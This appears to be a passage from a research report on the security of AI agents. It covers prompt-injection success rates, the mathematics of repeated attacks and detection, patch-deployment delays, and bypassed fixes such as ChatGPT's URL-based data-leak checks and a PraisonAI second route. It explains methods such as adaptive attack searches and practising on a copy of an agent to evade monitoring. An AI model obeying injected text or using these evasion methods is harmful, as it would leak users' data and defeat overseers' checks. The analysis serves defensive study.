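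Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they deliberately favoured the attacker. They allowed plenty of computing power and gave the search attack information such as a classifier's confidence. Even so, successful attacks often needed few queries. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Most searches made little further progress after 100 to 200 queries. The study left out designs that settle an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of these attacks could not have worked against them.

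### Whether newer models are harder to attack

All of those tests used models from 2025 or earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held in March and April 2025, which gives the fullest picture of how well agents resisted attacks early that year. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but that was more than 62,000, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

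The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. These attacks had all already worked at least once, so the high success rate measures how well good attacks can be reused more than how easily a newcomer would find one.

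More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to attack. Reasoning for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all.

The overall success rate in the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was 3.2%, almost the same as in 2025. The scenarios and the rules for success were different, so we can't tell from these figures whether models improved.

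A better comparison would run the same attacks on successive models. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for jailbreaks, using 11 published methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family. This is good evidence of progress against known jailbreaks, but weaker evidence of progress against new ones, since developers could have trained the later models on methods that were already public. It also provides little evidence about injections hidden in an agent's email. Some small models resisted only because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to give a useful answer.

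The study also shows how much a success rate depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 responses in which the model had not openly refused. Their published accuracy figures imply that 73 were successes, meaning complete answers to the harmful question. One existing automated judge identified none of the 73. Another identified 72 but also counted more than 230 failures as successes. Changing the judge can therefore change a reported success rate more than a new generation of models does.

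AI companies report their own results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. The figures below come from press accounts of the cards.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent writing code, no safeguards | 0% within 200 attempts |
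| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks in 129 browser environments, before safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 5.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Known attacks on one type of agent input | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks by OpenAI's attack model | About 0.05% |
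| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |

The two Gray Swan results are the most comparable pair because they use the same outside benchmark and number of attempts. The attack success rate fell by nearly two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The Decoder reports both results, along with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5.

The more dramatic fall in the browser tests, from 31.5% to zero, is harder to interpret. The Opus 4.8 figure is for the model before its safeguards acted, but The Decoder presents the Opus 5 result as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, which probably includes safeguards. Some of the difference may therefore come from classifiers and other protections around the model.

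Results from different companies are even harder to compare. As VentureBeat points out, GPT-5.5's score measures resistance to known attacks, while Anthropic's 31.5% comes from an attacker that adapted in real time. In its launch materials for Gemini 3, Google claimed stronger resistance but gave no number. OpenAI's own results can be compared with one another when the tests match. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates of 3.32% and 2.94% on OpenAI's indirect attacks for the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Sol's much lower rate for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, comes from a different set of attacks.

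The two Opus 4.6 results, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, show that the success rate of attacks on a model depends on its task. Attacks never succeeded when Opus 4.6 was writing code but succeeded in most tests when it was operating a screen. Agent developers need a figure for their own combination of model, tools and safeguards, and a system card can give them only a rough idea of it.

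### What a low success rate means over many attempts

An attacker needs to succeed only once. The calculation for a developer trying to reproduce a reported attack therefore applies to attackers too. With a success rate of $p$ per independent attempt, their chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
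| 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

If each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the rate is cut to 0.05%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That may deter someone who has to write each attack by hand, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone whose software sends attacks automatically. A code patch that works reduces the success rate to zero for the route it closes, however many attempts the attacker makes along that route.

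Opus 5 may still have a small weakness even though no attacks succeeded in the test. If the true success rate were 2.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent attempts. Opus 5 may also be vulnerable to attacks that the test did not include.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. For Opus 4.6 operating a screen, a rate of 17.8% per attempt would imply an 86% chance of success within ten attempts and near certainty within 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%. The likely explanation is that some scenarios were easy to attack and others close to impossible, so repeating the attempt soon stopped helping. (The test may also have been small. The figures of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them are what 11 and 8 successes out of 14 would give.)

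An attacker who learns from failures can instead succeed more often than the formula predicts. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model in Nasr and colleagues' study got uniformly low scores at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Its chance of success rose over time, so the average over its early attempts would have greatly understated the risk.

Many agents run on the same model, which is another reason the outcomes of attacks on different victims are linked. Suppose someone sends one hostile email to 200 agents, each with a 0.5% chance of obeying it. The average number of victims is one, whether or not the agents fail independently. If they do, there will usually be zero, one or two victims. If they all react identically, there is a 99.5% chance of no victims and a 0.5% chance of 200. Real agents fall somewhere in between, because they have different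 tools and instructions and a model may react differently to the same text on different runs.

Defenders can also reduce $k$, even if they can't change $p$. Suppose that a monitoring system notices each failed attempt with probability $d$ and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If $p$ is 0.5%, a defender who notices only 5% of failed attacks reduces the attacker's eventual chance of success from near certainty to about 9%. Noticing half of them reduces it to 1%. A mediocre detector can be valuable if someone acts on its alarms. This helps explain why classifiers that a persistent attacker can defeat in the laboratory may still be useful in practice.

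The calculation assumes that the attacker stays out. Someone using a stolen or free account can switch to another, and someone planting text on web pages can use a new page. Because anyone can get access to most leading models, an attacker can also build a similar agent, practise on it through hundreds of failed attempts, and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's monitoring system then has only one attempt to detect, and that attempt is much more likely to succeed. Model developers could notice the practice runs if they take place on the developers' own servers, but not if the attacker has downloaded the model's weights.

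### The argument over "unpatchable" flaws

Many security researchers call such weaknesses unpatchable because some attacks have still succeeded after every repair so far. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to AI flaws in general. Its main example is image classifiers, which mislabel pictures that an attacker has subtly altered. Researchers have studied this problem for over a decade with little progress on robustness, whereas developers often fix a software vulnerability with a small change to the code. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

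But Sinha and colleagues point out that ordinary security has unpatchable flaws too. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to patch in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. Defenders block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues propose handling AI flaws the same way. They would treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and record each specific form of it as a separate vulnerability, much as software catalogues distinguish a type of mistake from the individual bugs it causes.

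The reply shows that an unpatchable flaw need not make a technology unusable. It doesn't show that model weaknesses are typical of software vulnerabilities, most of which, at least among those catalogued, have a fix that owners can install. Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol are famous partly because they are exceptions. The protocol is also a different kind of problem, since fixing it would require many networks to change together. Sinha and colleagues themselves note that AI systems are not yet tied to insecure foundations to the same extent.

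Some of the disagreement arises because people use "unpatchable" to make two different claims. One is that developers can't make a weakness less dangerous, and the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 count against it. The other is that nobody can show that a particular weakness is gone, which is true of current models. Nasr and colleagues observe that the most an attack test can do for a defense is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Tests of a code patch have the same limit, but a reviewer can also read the changed lines and reason about inputs that nobody has tried, which nobody can yet do reliably for a model.

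A weakness in the model also isn't necessarily a flaw in the whole agent. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. For example, an agent without permission to send email can't leak a file that way, even if a stranger's text misleads it.

A new model version therefore lowers the attack success rate $p$ but doesn't provide a value for $F$ in the exposure formula. A forecast for model weaknesses would be more useful if it predicted how fast $p$ falls for a given kind of agent and how many attempts an attacker can make before someone intervenes.

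## How long fixes take to reach deployed agents

A patched release or a better-trained model protects an agent only once the agent is running it. For conventional software, the delay in installing fixes is relatively well measured, because security companies scan their customers' machines for old versions. There are far fewer measurements for agents, and the delay depends heavily on who runs the software.

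### What Verizon measured

Organisations have the most reason to fix the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that they fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11.

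Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, so the median fix time of 43 days must cover only those flaws. If it covered all of them, at least half would have been fixed. Edgescan's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) puts the share that organisations hadn't fixed on any machine at 16%, up from 12%. The remaining 58% were fixed on some machines but not on others.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share of cases still open at various times after CISA listed the flaw:

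| Days after CISA listing | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 280 | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Organisations can fix 91% of cases within a year and still fully fix only 26% of flaws, because a full fix has to include every affected machine. If an organisation has 14 affected machines, each with an independent 91% chance of getting the patch, the chance that all 14 get it is about 27%. At 95% per machine it would be 49%, so a few more missed machines can change Verizon's 26% figure a lot. A full fix also isn't complete until the last machine is patched, which is probably why Verizon's median time to a full fix is 43 days, while the median for a single closed case in Qualys' data is nine days from detection.

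The exact share of cases that stay open for a long time is uncertain. Qualys' main analysis, which uses calendar years, has about 12% of cases still open after 90 days, compared with 21% in the table.

Qualys and Edgescan disagree about why things got worse. Qualys blames volume. The number of cases rose 78% in a year, while the median time to close one stayed at nine days and the average fell from 32.0 days to 23.6. Qualys takes the lower average as evidence that teams were working faster than ever. But the average includes only closed cases, as Qualys warns, so leaving slow cases open lowers it, and more cases did stay open that year. Edgescan thinks volume can't explain the whole drop and that teams spent their time on less important flaws. Neither company's figures settle the question, and both companies sell products to fix the problem they describe.

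AI-assisted searches for flaws were probably not the cause, since the data end in October 2025, before such searches took off, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out. The thousands of flaws now waiting in Anthropic's disclosure queue will add to the patching workload.

### Why owners wait, and when waiting is sensible

Before installing a patch, a company has to find the affected machines, test that the patch doesn't break anything, and get permission to take a system offline, often during a scheduled maintenance period. Any of these steps can stall. Qualys attributes the vulnerabilities that stay unpatched partly to unclear ownership, old systems, and machines too important to interrupt.

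Machines that the IT department doesn't know about raise the average time to fix the most. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a widely used Java framework, the average was 266 days, 5.4 times the median. Qualys attributes gaps like this to forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff set up without telling IT.

Rushing out a fix can break the systems it is meant to protect. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported. Skipping tests lowers the risk of a break-in by getting the patch out sooner, but it raises the risk of an outage. When attackers may never use the flaw, the untested patch can be the greater risk.

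Fast updating can also spread an attack, if an attacker gets a malicious version into a package that thousands of projects update automatically. Some projects therefore use a "cooldown", a deliberate wait before they adopt any new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) distinguishes this from delay through inattention. Agent owners have reason to consider a cooldown too, since investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, according to Li and colleagues. But a cooldown can also delay genuine security fixes, unless they are labelled so that owners can exempt them.

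The US government has responded by setting priorities. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order to federal civilian agencies issued on 10 June, bases the urgency of each patch on four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the machine or only partial control?

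*CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions at their most dangerous. In return, they may defer low-risk patches. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch, which makes sense because CISA (2026) expects AI to shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The 180 days agencies were given to prepare for the new deadlines end on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules.

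A three-day deadline is very ambitious. In Qualys' data, around 60% or more of cases were still open a week after detection in each of the four years, despite new tools and earlier government deadlines. But the directive requires that speed only for the most dangerous flaws.

Among agent flaws, the directive works best for those in code. CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions by CVE number. A flaw in an agent framework can have a CVE number, but a model's tendency to follow instructions in hostile emails usually doesn't, so the directive would set no deadline for dealing with it.

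### Four kinds of deployment

| Deployment | Who must act | What delays them |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that its provider updates centrally | The provider, plus any customer who has chosen to stay on an old version | Retesting, and worry that the new version will behave differently |
| Hosted agent with customer settings | The provider for code, the customer for permissions | Nobody reviews settings that seem to work |
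| Self-installed framework | Each owner | Not hearing of the release, testing, and forgotten installations |
| Downloaded model weights | Everyone who holds a copy | The publisher can't recall copies and may not know who has them |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. But a customer who has built a product on one version may ask to keep it, because a new version can answer the same instructions differently and the customer would have to retest the whole product. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers keep an old version, or for how long. The provider can end the delay by switching the old version off, but this breaks products that depend on it.

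With a hosted agent, the provider can patch the code overnight, but a customer who gave the agent access to every shared folder still has to remove that access. The closest measurements are Verizon's figures for companies' cloud accounts at outside suppliers. It took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. Half of the multifactor authentication problems (involving a second proof of identity at login) were resolved within a month, though only 23% of the suppliers fixed all of theirs. If agent permissions are similar, changing a setting could take much longer than installing a patch. This delay would matter a great deal for model weaknesses, because removing a permission is often the best available protection against them.

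Self-installed frameworks are closest to ordinary software, and the owner may be one person with no IT department. By mid-April, OpenClaw's owners had faced 470 advisories in eleven weeks, about six a day. One release can fix many flaws, so owners didn't need to update six times a day, but they could hardly have assessed each advisory separately. Companies also struggle to patch comparable software. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found that, of the product types it compared, development tools had the highest share of machines left unpatched against known exploited flaws.

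Downloaded weights are the hardest to fix. The publisher can release a more resistant model, but the old file keeps working on any computer that has it, and people may have copied it or trained their own versions from it. Users who switch must retest everything, as customers of hosted models do, but no provider can force them to switch by shutting off the old version.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked servers on the public internet running Ollama, a popular program for using downloaded models on one's own hardware. Each server reports its version number, so the researchers could tell whether it predated the fix for a given flaw. They followed five fixes up to 13 February 2026. The share of vulnerable servers fell, but the researchers attribute this mainly to changes in which servers were online. Old servers may have gone offline while new ones started with the latest version, so the fall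 is weak evidence that owners are patching. The study also covers flaws in Ollama's code rather than in the models, and a fully updated copy can still run an old model.

### Tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which small programs called MCP servers each offer some tools. An agent's owner may use several servers from different authors, each updated separately.

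Owners have to know which MCP servers an agent uses before they can patch them. With ordinary software packages, a scanner can read a file that lists a program's dependencies and compare it with a database of known flaws. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no standard equivalent for MCP. The most common name for the settings file appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that used one, and there was no vulnerability database for MCP servers. When *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers, there was also no standard way to report flaws.

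Updating can also break the agent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and later versions of MCP servers and found that developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. An owner whose agent relies on one of those tools has a good reason to delay the update, even if it contains a security fix.

The available timings cover writing fixes, not installing them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that maintainers took 37.3 days on average to fix a reported flaw. Flaws without a fix had been public for 92.3 days on average when the study ended, so the true average wait must be longer than 37 days. Maintainers gave high priority to 33 of the 53 flaws and didn't respond to three. These delays belong to $F$ in the exposure formula. The owners' delay, $L$, adds to them, and no one appears to have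 measured it for tool servers.

### Counting exposed OpenClaw installations

The most widely quoted figures on deployed agents come from SecurityScorecard, a company that scans the internet for insecure systems. In February 2026 it looked for OpenClaw control panels that anyone online could reach. By default, OpenClaw listened on every network connection, including the public internet, so an owner could accidentally expose an installation.

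SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed installations in the first 24 hours, and the company flagged 35.4% of them as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* counts 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses but calls 63% of them vulnerable. SiliconANGLE (2026) says that 12,812 installations would have let an attacker run code remotely.

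Some of these totals differ because SecurityScorecard's online dashboard updates every 15 minutes and journalists looked at it at different times. Penligent relays press counts from the dashboard of 135,000 and later 220,000. It also cites a version of the research with 42,900 addresses, about 15,200 of them open to remote code execution, which matches the company's 35.4%. The 63% is harder to explain. The 12,812 installations are 32% of 40,214, or 45% when divided by the number of addresses, so the 63% presumably includes other kinds of flaw.

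None of these counts measures how long owners take to patch. SecurityScorecard says exposure to a flaw usually falls after the first scan as owners patch, but OpenClaw's rose because new people kept installing it. The total could have grown even if every existing owner had updated promptly. The counts are also old. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that activity around OpenClaw was falling from its spring peak by the end of their study, which included June data.

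OpenClaw's developers fixed three serious flaws in a release on 29 January, but most of the installations that SecurityScorecard found in a scan less than two weeks later were running older versions, Techzine reports. Even organisations with professional security teams still had 68% of cases open a week after CISA told them that attackers were using the flaw, according to Qualys' data. Someone would have to follow the same installations for several months to find out whether OpenClaw's owners are slower.

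### What the lag does to exposure

A rough calculation shows how much the type of deployment could matter. Suppose that a fix is ready on the day a flaw becomes public and attacks start the same day, so that $F$ and $T$ are both zero and a system's exposure is simply its owner's delay. Suppose also that installation times are exponential, which means that an unpatched system has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day. With a median of 43 days, the share of systems still unpatched after $t$ days is

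$$S(t) = 2^{-t/43}$$

Half are unpatched after 43 days, a quarter after 86 and an eighth after 129. The mean delay is

$$\frac{43}{\ln 2} \approx 62 \text{ days}$$

The mean time for a fix to reach deployed systems is longer than the median because the slowest systems raise it. If a provider updates every system centrally within a day, the mean is at most one day.

Now suppose that a share $c$ of systems never gets the patch. Their exposure has no end, so the mean needs a cut-off. Over the first $H$ days it is approximately

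$$cH + 62(1-c)$$

| Share never patched | Mean exposure in the first year | Mean exposure in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 days | 62 days |
| 5% | 77 days | 95 days |
| 9% | 89 days | 122 days |
| 16% | 110 days | 169 days |

The 9% is the share of Qualys' cases still open after a year, and the 16% is the share of flaws that Verizon's organisations hadn't fixed anywhere. If 9% of systems are neglected, they account for more than half of all exposure over two years, but they raise the median patching time only from 43 days to about 49. A company with neglected systems can therefore look almost as good as one without them if it reports only its median.

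Real patching does seem to leave such a remainder. If patching followed the exponential curve, about three-quarters of the systems still unpatched on day 280 would be patched in the next 84 days. In Qualys' data, the unpatched share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% over that period, so owners had nearly stopped patching the systems that remained.

The 43-day median comes from whole organisations, so it is probably too long for a single installation. Qualys' table can be used to check the estimate for individual machines. Joining its points with straight lines gives a mean exposure of about 68 days in the first year after CISA's listing, even though owners had fixed half the cases by about day 18. An exponential curve with the same 18-day median would give only 26 days, because it leaves out the long tail of slow fixes. The first estimate of 62 days is therefore about right for machines in large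 organisations, but partly by luck, because it used too long a median and also left out that tail, and the two errors roughly cancel. It is unknown whether the estimate is right for agents.

Central updating is also less of an advantage if customers can refuse the update. If 91% of a hosted model's customers move to a safer version within a day and 9% stay on the old one for a year, mean exposure over that year is about 34 days. Even 2% staying behind would raise it from one day to about eight. (Both percentages are invented for hosted models, and the calculation treats the new version as a complete fix.)

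## How attackers return after a fix

Some fixes don't keep attackers out permanently, and an attacker who understood the old flaw has a head start in finding another way in. The exposure estimates so far leave this out because they treat a fix as final once a system has it. People use "re-exploitation" for at least four different events, each with its own remedy.

### Four ways back in

| What attackers use | State of the earlier fix | Example | Remedy |
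|---|---|---|---|
| A system that never got the patch | Works, but isn't on that system | A graphics driver on Android phones | Deliver and install the patch |
| An incomplete fix | Stops the reported attack but leaves another route to the same harm | A size check in Linux | Repair the cause |
| A variant | Works, but the same mistake exists elsewhere | OpenClaw's checks on display names | Search for the mistake in other places |
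| A reintroduced flaw | Worked until a later change undid it | Safari's record of visited pages | Test every route after each change |

The chip designer ARM writes the driver for a graphics chip in many Android phones. It fixed a flaw in the driver in October 2022, and in November Google found attackers using the flaw. Android did not include the fix until April 2023, according to Google (2023), so even careful owners had no patch to install before then. Beer (2022), of Google's Project Zero, reported that fixes for another flaw in the same chips had not reached phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. Agents may face similar delays, since users of a product built on OpenClaw, such as KimiClaw, presumably get OpenClaw's fixes only when the product's maker passes them on.

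An incomplete fix is installed but doesn't fully remove the vulnerability. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) gives an example from a Linux file system that used a number from disk without checking it. The first patch rejected any number above a maximum. But the program could wrongly treat a very large number as negative, which passed the check because it was below the maximum. The complete patch came 18 days later.

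A variant is the same mistake in another place, so one may remain even when the first patch fully fixed the original flaw. OpenClaw's 13 advisories about display names are examples, because the code for different messaging platforms repeated one mistake. Google calls a patch complete only if it is both correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any more, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place with the same mistake.

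The Safari flaw returned after a repair that met both standards. Stone (2022), also of Project Zero, traced it through the browser's change history. In 2013 the developers closed every route to the flaw, including routes the original report hadn't mentioned, and added a test. Two large clean-ups of the code in late 2016 then removed the protection, and the test didn't catch this because it covered a different route from the one that reopened. The second clean-up changed 95 files, and Stone doubts that any reviewer could have worked out the security effect of each edit. The flaw stayed in Safari for five years, until Apple fixed it again in January 2022 because attackers were using it.

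### How often fixes fail in ordinary software

Google checks whether each zero-day it knows attackers have used resembles a flaw that was already public. The share that did was 25% in 2020 and 41% (17 of 41) in 2022. Eight of those 17 resembled flaws that attackers had already used as zero-days in 2020 or 2021.

Google's term "variants" includes flaws left by incomplete fixes and flaws that were fixed but later reintroduced. Stone (2022) listed nine variants found by mid-June of that year. Two were old flaws that returned when later changes undid their fixes. In others, including one in Windows and one in Chromium (the open-source basis of the Chrome browser), the developers had blocked the attack route used in the demonstration but had not fixed the underlying error.

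The rise from 25% to 41% may have causes other than worse patches. Google suggests that defenders may have become better at detecting and recognising variants, or that attackers may have used them more often.

These figures are shares of attacks, so they don't mean that 41% of fixes fail. Three other studies start from the fixes. Qi and colleagues went through vulnerabilities in open-source software by hand to find out why some had more than one patch. In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) used software to look for later patches that completed earlier ones. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) built working demonstrations of flaws in packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, and tried them on the patched versions.

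| Study | Sample | Fixes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches | 641 incomplete (2.6%) and 119 that introduced a new bug (0.5%) |
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 patches | 476 that needed a supplementary patch (5.9%), including 239 confirmed as a security risk without one (3.0%) |
| Afonso and colleagues | 906 patches that they could install and test | 94 that did not stop the original demonstration (10.4%) |

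The first two studies roughly agree if Woo and colleagues' stricter count is the right comparison. Both probably miss some failures. Qi and colleagues relied on the public catalogue to list every patch under the original CVE number, but a follow-up sometimes gets a number of its own. For 84.6% of the unreliable patches that Woo and colleagues found, public reports didn't disclose that a second patch was necessary. (The trend may at least be favourable in the Linux kernel, where *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) describes a gradual decline, though from only 26 classified cases.)

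If 3% of fixes are incomplete and a full repair takes another 100 days (an invented figure), mean exposure rises by three days, far less than the roughly 62 days added by slow installation. But attackers don't pick flaws at random, and they can study a patch to learn where to look. Suppose developers fix 1,000 flaws and 30 of the fixes are incomplete. If attackers exploit 10 of those 30, along with 15 unrelated flaws, 40% of their zero-days are variants even though 97% of the fixes were complete. A low failure rate is therefore compatible with Google's 41%.

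Afonso and colleagues' 10.4% covers a different failure, since these 94 patches did not stop even the reported attack. Some of the advisories may simply give the wrong version number, as two databases did when they listed Langflow 1.8.2 as safe. When the researchers tried the demonstration attacks on the newest release of each package, only two packages were still exploitable. But those two had more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, and every advisory listed their latest releases as safe.

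The same method can't detect when a patch blocks the demonstration but leaves a second route open, so some of the 812 patches that passed may be incomplete.

### Repeated flaws in the same package

Afonso and colleagues also counted recurrences. They define an advisory as a recurrence if the same package already had a flaw of the same class, the earlier patch blocked the earlier attack, and the new flaw affects a version released after that patch. Recurrences made up between 1% and 10% of each year's advisories up to 2024, 14% in 2025, and 45% (125 of 278) in the first seven months of 2026.

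OpenClaw has 56 advisories in the data and accounts for 50 of the 125 recurrences. That count is weaker evidence of bad fixes than it seems, because the study covers only four classes of flaw. Once a package has had a patched flaw in each class, almost any later advisory counts as a recurrence, even if all the earlier fixes were sound. Without OpenClaw, the share is 34%, still far above earlier years.

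In AI agents and tools, the median recurrence came 11 days after the previous advisory, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries. The 11 days measure the time between advisories, not how long an attacker needs to get round a patch. OpenClaw's audits produced advisories in bursts, which would shorten the gap. In the older libraries, most recurrences that followed a gap of more than a year came out between February and May 2026. Afonso and colleagues think that AI-assisted searches for flaws may explain this timing, or that AI coding tools may be adding flaws of the same classes, but their data can't establish either.

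To find out whether a recurrence was a failed fix, somebody has to read both patches.

### A second route in PraisonAI

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, used to load extra tools automatically from a code file in its working folder, so hostile code in that file could run on the owner's machine. To fix this flaw, CVE-2026-40287, the developers made PraisonAI refuse to load such files unless the owner had switched the feature on. They added this check in two places. A third piece of code, which loads tools when a template overrides the usual ones, also loaded these files but lacked the check.

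The second route got its own number, CVE-2026-44334, and its advisory calls it a patch bypass. Garware (2026) reconstructed the sequence in *Beyond the Patch* by planting a harmless file and checking whether each route ran it while the feature was off.

| PraisonAI version | Route in the original report | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Ran the file | Ran the file |
| 4.6.31 | Did not run it | Ran the file |
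| 4.6.32 | Did not run it | Did not run it |

A tester who only repeated the published attack on version 4.6.31 would have declared the flaw fixed.

A failed attack can also mislead when the tester has installed the program wrongly or the program rejects all input, because every attack then fails and the program looks secure. Garware therefore added a positive control, an authorised action that has to succeed for the result to count. With the feature switched on, each route had to load the harmless file, or the verdict was "inconclusive" instead of "no violation observed". Garware then put twelve faults into the test, such as a missing component or a marker left over from an earlier run, and none produced a false verdict of safety.

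The study also found errors in the records of which versions were fixed. The records for the original PraisonAI flaw list 4.5.139 as the fixed release, but the guard first appears in 4.5.140. Third-party databases also implied that version 1.11.0 of CrewAI, another agent framework, was free of a file-writing flaw that it still had. An owner who installed exactly the listed version of either framework would still have been vulnerable.

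None of this shows how common second routes are. Garware chose six cases by hand, and built the study around PraisonAI because its bypass was already on record. For the other five cases, in the frameworks CrewAI, Langroid and Agno, Garware compared a route before and after its fix and did not look for a separate one, so "one in six" is not a failure rate. Estimating one would require a random sample of fixes and a search for other routes around each. The PraisonAI test also called the loading code directly, which shows that the guard was missing but doesn't reproduce a complete attack over a network.

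PraisonAI's developers may not have finished either. When Garware wrote, the public record described yet another unguarded route that they had not fixed.

The advisory describes an attack through a web request that requires no login, so this seems to be an ordinary code flaw. Its history resembles the Chromium case and the repeated bypasses of OpenClaw's command filter.

### Bypasses in commercial agents

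When a company runs an agent on its own servers, outsiders can't install the old and new versions to compare them, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers who report a flaw, test the company's fix and publish the dates.

The longest such record is of ChatGPT leaking data through web addresses. A website receives the address each visitor requests, so if hostile text gets an agent to put private data into an address and open it, whoever runs the site can read the data. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this leak in early 2023 and gives its history in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The dates for ShadowLeak come from an announcement by the security company Radware, reprinted by CIO Influence (2025), and the dates for ZombieAgent come from Radware's *ZombieAgent*.

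| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Rehberger reports the leak to OpenAI |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adds a check on addresses |
| 2024 | Rehberger presents ways round the check |
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak, a leak of email data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent |
| About August 2025 | OpenAI strengthens the check |
| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI tells Radware that it has fixed ShadowLeak |
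| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports ZombieAgent, which gets round the stronger check |
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI fixes ZombieAgent |

Radware says the stronger check let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it. The ZombieAgent attack worked within this rule and still extracted data, a little at a time. Radware reported it 23 days after hearing that ShadowLeak was fixed, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later. Rehberger had described the basic idea in 2023, about two years before the 2025 fix that failed to block it.

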